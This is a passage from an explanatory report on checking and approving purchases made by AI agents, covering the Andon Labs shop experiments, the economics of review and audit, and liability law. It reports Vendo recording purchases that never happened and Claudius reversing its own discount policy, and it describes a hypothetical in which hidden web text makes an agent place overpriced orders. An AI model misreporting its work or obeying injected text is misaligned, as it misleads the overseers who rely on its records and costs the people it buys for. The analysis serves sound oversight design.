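In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and stocked the shop.

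The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching them. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes, which it priced below cost. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

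Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The CEO set sales targets and told Claudius, the agent running the shop, that "All financial decisions require CEO approval." Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. The experiment therefore tested an AI reviewer mainly on discounts and refunds, which, like bad purchases, cost the shop money.

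Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the CEO approved 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the whole sale each time. Some of those refunds may have been fair, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were mistakes. It suspects the shop began to make money in spite of the CEO.

Anthropic gives more credit to procedure. It told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. The stock system now showed what each item had cost. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts, and a separate AI agent took over custom merchandise, leaving Claudius to sell food and drink. These changes overlapped, and customers were also tiring of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change helped.

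### Why a second check may add nothing

One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the CEO both liked the idea, and the CEO drafted terms for 400 pounds. Then another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that the CEO shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as expected of two AI agents built on the same model.

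If one check catches 60% of bad purchases, a second check can add only what it catches among the other 40%, so it adds less when it shares the first check's blind spots.

| Second check | Share of the remaining 40% it catches | Caught by the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 0% | 60% |
| Similar to the first | 30% | 72% |
| Independent, but catches only 40% of bad purchases | 40% | 76% |
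| Independent and just as good | 60% | 84% |

A weaker reviewer that misses different problems can be more useful as a second check than another copy of a strong reviewer. But two reviewers will refuse more good purchases than one. If a purchase must pass two independent checks, and each wrongly refuses 5% of good purchases, together they refuse almost 10%.

Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, though models trained on much the same text could still share some weaknesses. Giving the reviewer different information is probably a safer way to make it independent of the buying agent. A copy of the clinic's AI agent would probably approve the $3,900 toner purchase if it saw only the order and the price comparison. It would have a good chance of stopping the purchase if the clinic also gave it the printer lease and asked whether anything in the clinic's records made the order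 a mistake.

As CEO, Seymour Cash had to raise sales as well as judge refunds, so it had a reason to please the customers requesting them. Its record doesn't show that AI reviewers in general are lenient. In Anthropic's later experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check with one narrow job did far better than the human testers. A company that wouldn't let its sales manager approve refunds should keep sales and refund approval separate for AI agents too.

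Someone also has to check the AI reviewer. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to verify that oversight. A purchasing department's problem is easier, because it can test an AI reviewer with planted errors, as it might test a human approver. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

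### Eggs for a kitchen with no stove

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the company gave an AI agent called Luna a company credit card and told it to set up a San Francisco shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but scheduled no staff. It also ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

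Accounts of Luna's independence differ. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes the AI agent ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards without human approval, and contacting "the Board" when a checkout tool broke. These accounts can all be true if only large purchases needed approval.

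Such a threshold would miss purchases like those made at the company's café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026. Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling, according to the Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

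PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's order deadlines five times and had to buy from an expensive grocery delivery service instead.

These mistakes needed different checks. A simple rule about order frequency would have caught the ten orders in two days. A manager who approved only large purchases would never have seen the eggs, and a copy of Mona reviewing the order might well have suggested the same oven. A barista could have rejected the eggs in a few seconds. The best reviewer is often the person who will use the purchase, whatever their rank.

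Another failure came from poor records. Before a Fortune conference, journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs AI agent that was buying supplies for the event. Vendo was suspicious enough to reject a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that, with dozens of requests at once, it recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. A program that compared Vendo's records with the shops' order confirmations would have found the false entries without any judgement.

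A person can also be involved in a purchase without reviewing it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that AI agents make all the business decisions for the company's vending machines, including what to stock and which suppliers to use, and that staff may help with the ordering if an agent asks. An employee who enters an agent's order may contribute only labour.

The café has struggled. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI model often cost at least as much as the day's revenue. An approver could have prevented some wasted eggs and delivery fees but wouldn't have brought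 in customers. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the original vending machine, a much simpler business, ran so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". Andon Labs has no comparable shop with a human approver, so its stories show what can go wrong but not how much approval would save.

### When a person's minute is worth spending

A review pays for itself if the loss it prevents is larger, on average, than its cost. Let p be the probability that a purchase is bad, L the loss if it is, d the share of bad purchases that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. The principal should review if

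p × L × d > c

Suppose a bad purchase loses $200 and the reviewer catches 60% of bad purchases, about what people managed in Yan's experiment when they had to approve every action. If the reviewer is paid $20 an hour and spends one minute on each purchase, a review costs 33 cents. Review is then worthwhile if the probability that a purchase is bad exceeds 0.333 / (200 × 0.6), which is about 0.28%, or one purchase in 360.

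| Loss from a bad purchase | Break-even error rate if the reviewer catches 60% | If the reviewer catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 11% | 48% |
| $30 | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| $200 | 0.28% | 1.2% |
| $3,900 | 0.014% | 0.061% |

The 14% figure is close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Even a reviewer who catches only 14% of bad orders is worth a minute's review time on a $3,900 order, unless fewer than about one in 1,600 such orders is bad.

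The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good purchases. If the reviewer refuses 6% of them and each refusal costs $5 in lost time or a missed offer, the break-even rate for a $200 loss rises from 0.28% to 0.53%.

The formula also leaves out approval fatigue, because it treats each review as separate. Suppose an office manager receives 60 orders a week, and each bad order loses $200. Six orders come from new sellers and have a 10% chance each of being bad. The other 54 are routine and have a 0.5% chance each. Every order is above the break-even rate of 0.28%, so by the formula, all 60 are worth reviewing.

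Without review, the average loss is $174 a week, of which $120 comes from the six new sellers. Reviewing only those six at a 60% catch rate saves $72 and costs $2 of the manager's time, a net gain of $70. Reviewing all 60 costs $20, and if the longer queue reduces the catch rate to 30%, it saves $52, a net gain of $32. Reviewing everything is better only if the catch rate stays above about 52%.

The manager therefore needs a way to tell risky orders from routine ones, which average error rates don't provide. A new payee, an unusual quantity and a price far from the last one paid are reasonable signs of risk, and software can check for them.

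### Mistakes that spread

So far a bad purchase has cost the same whether it happens once or repeatedly. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a model in which unreviewed mistakes lead to more mistakes. If a is the share of purchases that go through without review, the average cost of a purchase is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

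Here c is again the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed purchase (p × L in the earlier formula), and β measures how much errors spread. The first term is the cost of reviewing. The second is the harm from unreviewed purchases, which grows faster as their share rises.

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best policy is all or nothing. The principal should review every purchase if h is greater than c and none if it is smaller. If errors do spread, the cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

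−c + h + 2βha = 0, so a* = (c − h) / 2βh

This applies when the answer is between 0 and 1. If the answer is negative, the principal should review everything, and if it is above 1, the principal should review nothing.

Suppose β is 1.5, as in the book's examples, and a review costs c = 33 cents. If one purchase in 2,000 loses $200, the expected harm per purchase is 10 cents, or about 0.3c. The best share to leave unreviewed is then 0.7 / 0.9, or 78%, so the principal should review about a fifth of purchases. (The book describes this harm as a third of the review cost, but an exact third would leave 67% unreviewed.) If the harm rises to 0.8c, the share to review rises to 92%.

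The model assumes a perfect reviewer, because reviewed purchases cost c and never do any harm. A reviewer who catches only a share d still lets through harm of (1 − d)h on each reviewed purchase. Adding this to the formula, and assuming that those missed errors don't spread, changes the answer to

a* = (c − dh) / 2βh

| Expected harm per unreviewed purchase | Share to review with a perfect reviewer | With one who catches 60% |
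|---|---|---|
| 0.3c | 22% | 9% |
| 0.8c | 92% | 78% |
| c | 100% | 87% |
| 2c | 100% | 100% |

A fallible reviewer should review fewer purchases, because each review achieves less. Reviewing every purchase becomes worthwhile at dh = c, the same threshold as in the simple break-even rule.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured h or β for AI agents in real use, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also treats all purchases alike. A company would do better to work out a separate answer for each type of purchase, as the book recommends, than to review a random fifth of them all.

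### When to ask, and what to inspect

A reviewer can check a purchase while the AI agent is still working on it. *When Should Users Check?* began with a study of eight users of existing AI agents, seven of whom disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, they usually searched the whole record for the first mistake, explained how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything after that point.

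The study's scheduling model compares the time an extra check takes with the time spent finding and repairing mistakes. In its shopping task, an AI agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right. The chance of having made no mistakes falls to 77% after two steps, 59% after four and 34% after eight, so waiting until the end to check usually means a long repair.

Forty-eight people tried both a single check at the end and the model's schedule of checks on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The model's schedule reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 people (81%) preferred it. The time saved depended on when the mistake happened. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time for early mistakes and about 2% for mistakes in the middle, but added 4.5% for late mistakes.

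The participants knew that errors were likely, since six of each person's seven trials contained one, and a more reliable AI agent would justify fewer checks. The study also counted only time, and every mistake could be fixed by redoing some steps. For purchases, its main lesson is to decide early what to buy and how much. If the clinic's AI agent had asked "a year's supply?" before comparing sellers, the office manager could have mentioned the new printers. A check just before payment is still necessary when the order can't be undone. The study suggests compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent usually is.

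The reviewer also has to decide how much of the AI agent's search to repeat. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) consider a principal who must choose one of several options and can pay to learn what each is worth. An agent already knows what the options are worth, but it has its own preferences and may lie.

Inspecting without the agent's help can waste a lot of money. If one supplier in 100 has a good offer and each inspection costs 33 cents, finding it takes about 50 inspections on average, or $17. An agent can point to the offer, and one inspection confirms it. But always inspecting the agent's proposal can also be wasteful. If inspections are very expensive, the principal may do better to pick the option that looks best on average without inspecting anything. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that neither method alone guarantees any fixed share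 of the best achievable result.

Choosing the better of two simple policies does provide a guarantee, if asking the agent costs nothing:

- pick the option with the highest average value, without inspecting it
- set a minimum value, let the agent propose one option, inspect it, and accept it if it reaches the minimum.

The better of these two policies earns at least a third of the best achievable result, or half if every inspection costs the same. To prove the bound of a third, let A be the average value of the best-looking option, and B the average value of the best option after subtracting the cost of inspecting it. Against the least helpful agent, no method can earn more than A + B. Picking without inspecting earns A, and the single proposal earns at least half of B. If the better policy earns M, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so the best achievable result is at most 3M.

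A guarantee of one third is low, but it holds in the worst case and doesn't require the principal to know what the agent wants, so it suits a shopper who can't tell whether an AI agent earns a commission. The result also supports inspecting the one proposed purchase properly, against a standard set beforehand, instead of glancing at all the alternatives. However, the proof assumes that an inspection reveals the purchase's true value, and a one-minute look at an order often won't reveal it.

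### Checking after the money has gone

An audit doesn't delay purchases, and the auditor can see what arrived, but mistakes continue until somebody looks. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose AI agent may reorder supplies up to a fixed value. Hidden text on a supplier's web page makes the agent treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, all within its limit.

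A small random sample is good at finding this kind of repeated error. If an auditor checks 10% of purchases, the chance of picking at least one of k bad ones is 1 − 0.9^k. That is 10% for a single bad purchase, 65% for ten and 98.5% for 40. Even an auditor who recognises only 60% of the bad purchases in the sample has a 92% chance of noticing at least one of the 40. Because AI agents tend to repeat their mistakes, sampling should work better for them than for people, though it will still miss most one-off disasters.

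The time between audits also matters. Suppose each audit costs K, faults start at an average rate of m per week, and each fault costs D per week until the next audit finds it. A fault then lasts for half the interval between audits on average. With t weeks between audits, the weekly cost is K/t + mDt/2, which is lowest when

t = √(2K / mD)

If an audit takes an hour and costs $20, and a fault starts about once in 50 weeks and wastes $100 a week, the best interval between audits is about four and a half weeks. If the fault wastes $1,600 a week, the best interval is just over one week. An AI agent that places many orders therefore needs more frequent audits, even if it is no less reliable, because a fault can waste more each week. The purchase-card programme reviewed statements monthly, which is too slow for software that can place a month's orders in an afternoon.

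Audits can also show whether a principal can safely stop reviewing purchases in advance, but the auditor must check many purchases. If an auditor checks n random purchases and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). A hundred clean purchases show only that the rate is below about 3%, more than ten times the break-even rate of 0.28% for a $200 loss. Showing that the rate is below 0.28% takes about 1,080 clean purchases, or 1,800 if the auditor notices only 60% of the bad ones. A clinic might need years to place that many orders. A provider with a million customers could do the test in a day, and its customers should ask for the results.

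### What the principal can undo

An audit helps most when the principal can still reverse the purchase. Shops often accept returns, though usually not of perishable or custom-made goods. Somebody still has to notice the mistake in time and send the item back. The principal can often cancel an order that hasn't shipped. Software can also create a cancellation window with a countdown, as Yan suggests, but this works only if the user reads the notification.

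Paying on an invoice a month after delivery gives the principal even more time, but it protects much better against bad sellers than against bad purchasing decisions. The clinic could open the boxes before paying, and the bookkeeper would have four more weeks to notice that the supplier's bank details had changed. The clinic would still owe the money, however, for toner that arrived exactly as ordered, even if the toner was useless.

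Reversing an order also takes up other people's time. According to the Andon Labs account quoted in *I don’t see who I’m calling*, Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. A supplier might tolerate this from a new café for a while, then start charging for changes or stop answering.

If a reviewer would catch the same mistakes before payment as after it, checking first saves only the part of the loss that the principal couldn't recover later, u. On average, this saves p × d × u more per purchase, where p is the share of purchases that are bad and d is the share of bad purchases that the reviewer catches. The table assumes that p is 2% and d is 60%.

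| Purchase | Price | Lost even if someone notices soon afterwards | Extra saving from checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with free returns | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| Non-refundable train ticket | $60 | $60 | $0.72 |
| Sofa with a $90 collection fee | $700 | $90 | $1.08 |
| Year of toner from the real supplier, with a 15% return fee | $3,900 | $585 | $7.02 |
| The same toner, paid by bank transfer to a thief | $3,900 | up to $3,900 | up to $46.80 |

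Most approval thresholds depend on price, so they would stop the laptop and let the ticket through. A threshold based on the amount at risk after returns would do the opposite. The two toner orders have the same price, but the clinic could lose almost seven times as much on one as on the other. How the clinic pays and how confident it is in the seller matter more here than the total.

Price still matters because it usually limits how much money a buyer can lose on a purchase, but some losses are larger than the price. A $15 part that doesn't fit could close the clinic for a day, and a refund wouldn't bring back the patients it turned away. An AI agent also can't take back a home address it has given to a dishonest seller. A person who knows the clinic should review purchases like these before the order goes out, while the laptop can wait for the weekly audit.

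## Who bears the loss when an AI agent buys the wrong thing?

Some bad purchases will get past every check, and someone has to pay for the ones nobody can return. The rules on who pays can partly replace an approver, because whoever expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented them at the lowest cost.

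Suppose an AI agent sometimes misreads the total at a checkout, as Operator did with the eggs, and this costs each of its million users $3 a year. The provider could fix the fault for $500,000. A user could catch the errors by spending an hour a year checking totals, but few would do that to save $3. If users bear the loss, they will go on losing $3 million a year, but if the provider has to refund them, it will want to fix the fault.

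In the clinic's toner order, by contrast, the provider didn't know about the new printers, and the office manager could have mentioned them in one sentence. If the provider had to pay for the useless toner, the manager would have less reason to mention them. So neither party should bear every loss. Existing law, however, mostly assigns losses based on who made the contract and who had permission to use the card, rather than directly on who could have prevented the mistake.

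### Is the purchase binding?

In the US, a purchase that no human approved is usually as binding as any other. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 template for state laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the act, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). The act treats the software as a tool, so the intention to make a contract comes from the people who program and use it. The ordinary law on mistakes still applies.

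The Model Law on Automated Contracting takes a similar approach (UNCITRAL, 2025). The United Nations commission on trade law adopted it in 2024, and countries can choose whether to enact it. Under the Model Law, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system to perform it. That person can't escape responsibility merely because the result was unexpected.

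An optional article limits this rule. Under it, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the clinic's AI agent ordered 4,800 cartridges instead of 48, a supplier that normally sold the clinic four a month might be unable to enforce the order. An order for a year's supply at a discount wouldn't look strange enough for the article to apply.

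These rules establish that software can make a contract for its user, but not whether the user allowed a particular contract. For human agents, the legal answer depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes implied authority to do what the task requires. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's behaviour gives the seller good reason to believe that the agent may buy.

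An example from the law firm FBT Gibbons shows how hard this can be to apply. A user tells an AI agent to reorder the usual toner. The agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery, all within its spending limit. The settings allowed the purchase, but the user may never have meant to allow a new seller or the extra charge. The seller sees only an order from a recognised platform, so its belief that the agent had authority may depend more on the platform than on anything the user did.

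A user might do better if courts treated an AI agent like a human agent rather than as a tool. The user of a tool is responsible for whatever it orders, but someone who uses a human agent can argue that the agent exceeded its authority. As of October 2025, courts had not applied agency law to autonomous AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*.

The choice wouldn't help the clinic, because its AI agent had permission to buy toner. Fowler, who asked Operator only to find eggs, would have a stronger case. But Instacart saw a logged-in customer with a saved card, which looks much like apparent authority. A buyer who keeps the goods after learning of the purchase may also ratify it, which means approving it after the fact.

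### Trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where its own trading program placed most of the standing offers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers. Over the next six days, the old offers dwindled.

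B2C2, a trading firm, had designed its program to keep running when it had too few offers to calculate a price. The program would then price each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin, when the market rate was about 0.04. On 19 April, Quoine's software calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether with a market value of about 12 bitcoin.

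Quoine's chief technical officer learned of the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

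The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from writing the program up to the time of the trades. Quoine needed to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the price, and meant to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that the price was there mainly to keep the program running. The majority held that the trades stood and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. It refused to give the parties "another last look" at the terms, because they had chosen to trade without one.

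One judge dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades. Any human trader who saw them would have recognised a fundamental mistake, and B2C2 did recognise it the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The trades were also easy to reverse, and nobody else had yet come to rely on them.

The majority's decision matters to anyone who replaces an approver with a review after the purchase, because spotting a mistake the next morning may be useless unless the buyer has a right to reverse the purchase under the seller's terms or consumer law. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The clinic, as a business, would depend on its supplier's terms.

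The programmer test is also hard to apply to AI agents, because nobody at an AI company chooses what an agent will pay for toner. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, and its programmer had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. UNCITRAL considered a rule about the user's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

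### Getting the money back from the bank

Even if the contract is binding, a buyer may be able to recover the money through the bank. For US credit cards, the main protection is in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of Regulation Z. A cardholder owes at most $50 for "unauthorized use", which means that someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit.

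This protects victims of theft much better than users of AI agents. Under the official commentary on the rule, a cardholder who lets a family member or coworker use a card has to pay even if that person spends more than the cardholder allowed, unless the cardholder had already told the card company that the person no longer had permission. The same would probably apply to an AI agent that does more than its user allowed with a card the user gave it. Fowler could argue that he never gave Operator permission to pay, but if he kept the eggs, he benefited from the purchase.

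Apparent authority alone can decide a card dispute. In a US appeal published by FindLaw, both sides agreed that an employee had neither actual nor implied authority to use a company's American Express card. The court held that the company had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills. A principal who pays an AI agent's charges month after month without reading the statements could be found to have done the same.

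Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The means of access can be a card, a code or anything else that lets someone start a transfer, according to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

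If a customer argues that software isn't a "person", a bank could reply with two arguments that both leave the customer with the loss. The definition covers people and organisations, so the bank could say that the customer gave access to the company that runs the AI agent. It could also say that if the agent is only the customer's tool, the customer made the transfer, so it isn't unauthorised.

| What happened | US credit card | US debit card or consumer bank account |
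|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card and uses it | the customer owes at most $50 | up to $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, up to $500 after that, and no limit on some later losses if the customer ignores a statement for more than 60 days |
| An AI agent with permission to pay exceeds its instructions | the customer probably pays | the customer probably pays |
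| The goods never arrive | the customer can dispute the charge under Regulation Z | Regulation E gives no similar right, though the card network's rules may |

The debit limits come from *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. It also explains that a bank can't increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless, so someone who writes a PIN on a debit card and then loses the card is still protected. A customer who gives an AI agent access to the same account may lose that protection, even if they were careful.

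Credit and debit therefore differ most in the last row. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* notes that credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to make this claim when they only dislike what their AI agent chose. The card company has to investigate, but if the customer wins, the merchant usually bears the loss.

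Businesses have less protection. The $50 limit covers business credit cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms with the card company. For commercial transfers, if a bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. If the clinic's AI agent sent $3,900 to a thief's account through the clinic's own banking software, the clinic would probably have no claim against its bank.

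### Consent in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, but the customer may have to pay up to €50 after a theft, or the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving a password to an AI agent was grossly negligent.

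The directive also makes unattended purchases harder. For most online payments, the customer has to prove their identity in two different ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval has to be tied to a specific amount and payee. An AI agent that doesn't yet know the shop or the price can't get this approval in advance. But banks can skip the check for many payments under €30 and for sellers the customer has listed as trusted. Merchants can also take later payments under an agreement that the customer has already authenticated, as subscription services do. These agreements suit repeat orders from one shop, such as a standing order for toner, better than a search for the cheapest shop.

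The EU is replacing these rules. The European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive in 2023, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Commission's proposal would have given customers the same refund rights for payments started by merchants as for direct debits, which they can reclaim within eight weeks without giving a reason. That would protect customers much more than either of the US rules for unattended purchases made this way, but it would also leave merchants with more of the losses.

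### Claims against the AI provider

A customer who can't recover the money from the bank might still have a claim against the company behind the AI agent. Goodwin considers the dispute with the bank largely settled but the claim against the company wide open, because no statute covers it. The outcome would depend largely on what the user said, how the AI agent interpreted it and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an AI agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The passenger could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, even though nobody said so.

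Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that an AI agent can't be liable because it isn't a legal entity, but the company that runs it might count as the customer's legal agent. That company would then have a fiduciary duty, one of the highest standards in law, to act in the customer's interests and avoid conflicts of interest. This could give customers a remedy if an AI agent chose a more expensive product to earn a commission.

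The provider's terms affect whether such a claim succeeds. Stern and Greenwood found some terms that describe the provider as the customer's agent. They suggest that other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, which could avoid the fiduciary duty if the customer's actual dealings with them fit that description. Terms can also limit how much a customer can recover. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. That would cover the $31 eggs, but somebody paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $3,900 mistake.

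Companies are still working out how to divide these losses among themselves. Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya told a conference in June that liability was "wide open right now" and that companies were negotiating it one by one (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to push the risk onto the AI platform, but small ones may lack the bargaining power.

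Merchants may end up paying regardless of what the contracts say. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research and development firm, told the same conference that if an AI agent bought him an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would complain to Gap and expect a refund. Merchants' fraud checks wouldn't help much, because they look for stolen cards and hijacked accounts. FBT Gibbons points out that in this kind of dispute, the account, the card and the AI agent are all genuine.

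FBT Gibbons suggests that if nobody can explain how an instruction became an order, the loss may fall on whoever was best able to record it. That would usually be the AI provider. Signed mandates would help the provider show what the user allowed. Visa already requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Following these rules protects a company from Visa's penalties but doesn't stop its customers from suing.

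### Does the law require a human approver?

No general rule in the US or the EU requires human approval for ordinary purchases. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and UNCITRAL's model law both expressly allow contracts that nobody has reviewed. Public bodies often have their own rules about who may spend money, and a marketplace can require human review in its terms, as eBay does.

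Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to control borders. An AI agent that buys groceries or toner isn't on the high-risk list. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 generally requires only that people can understand the system, override it and stop it. It requires prior confirmation, by at least two people, only for acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera.

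An older EU rule comes closer to requiring an approver. Under the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay when they place an order, usually by pressing a button with a label such as "order with obligation to pay". If the shop doesn't do this, the order doesn't bind the consumer. The directive doesn't say whether an AI agent can press the button for the consumer. If it can't, many unattended purchases in the EU would bind the shop but not the buyer.

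### Is existing law enough?

Lawyers and payment specialists disagree about who bears the loss. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that several participants in a June discussion saw AI agents as a new version of an old problem, since the law has dealt with human intermediaries for centuries and automated trading for decades. In their view, a clear mandate answers most questions about consumer purchases, and businesses can settle the rest by contract.

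Others at the roundtable thought the law had gaps. It has no recognised way to delegate payment authority to software that isn't a legal person, and penalties that work on human agents don't work on AI agents. Consumers may not understand the mandates they sign, especially if they give instructions in a conversation. Participants also asked what should happen if a customer sets a £200 limit and the agent spends £202.

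Both sides are partly right, because existing law assigns the loss in most cases, but often not to the party who would bear it under Calabresi's principle. The table is a rough comparison for a US consumer who pays by credit card.

| Mistake | Who could prevent it most cheaply | Who probably pays now |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent buys toner for a printer that is about to go | the user | the user |
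| The seller sends something other than what it described | the seller | the seller |
| The AI agent misreads the total | the AI provider | the user, unless the provider or shop gives a refund |
| The AI agent goes over a limit that only its instructions contain | the AI provider | the user at first, with an uncertain claim against the provider |
| Hidden text on a website makes the AI agent buy from a thief | the AI provider, perhaps with the card network | unclear |

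The first two results are sensible. In the next two, the provider could prevent the mistake for all its users at once but may not have to pay for it. Competition might solve part of this problem without new law. A provider that promised to refund such mistakes would have a reason to prevent them, and the promise might attract cautious customers. But a promise to refund every unwanted purchase would invite false claims, so the provider would need good records of what each user asked for.

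The roundtable also discussed a legal duty for AI agents to act in consumers' best interests, and compulsory insurance for larger transactions. Participants had little faith in disclosure, since few people read it. A best-interests duty would be most useful against commissions that an approver can't see. Insurance would ensure that a small provider could pay, and an insurer might charge less for an AI agent with hard spending limits, which would directly reward good checks.

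Some reforms are under way. The UK Treasury has indicated that its new payment rules will cover AI agents. The European Law Institute, a body of legal experts, adopted model rules in 2025 for consumers who make contracts through digital assistants. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for contracts between businesses, which the institute had not yet approved as of May. Courts may decide who bears the loss before these reforms do. The roundtable's participants expected lawsuits soon, including some over AI agents that run up large bills while doing exactly what their users asked.
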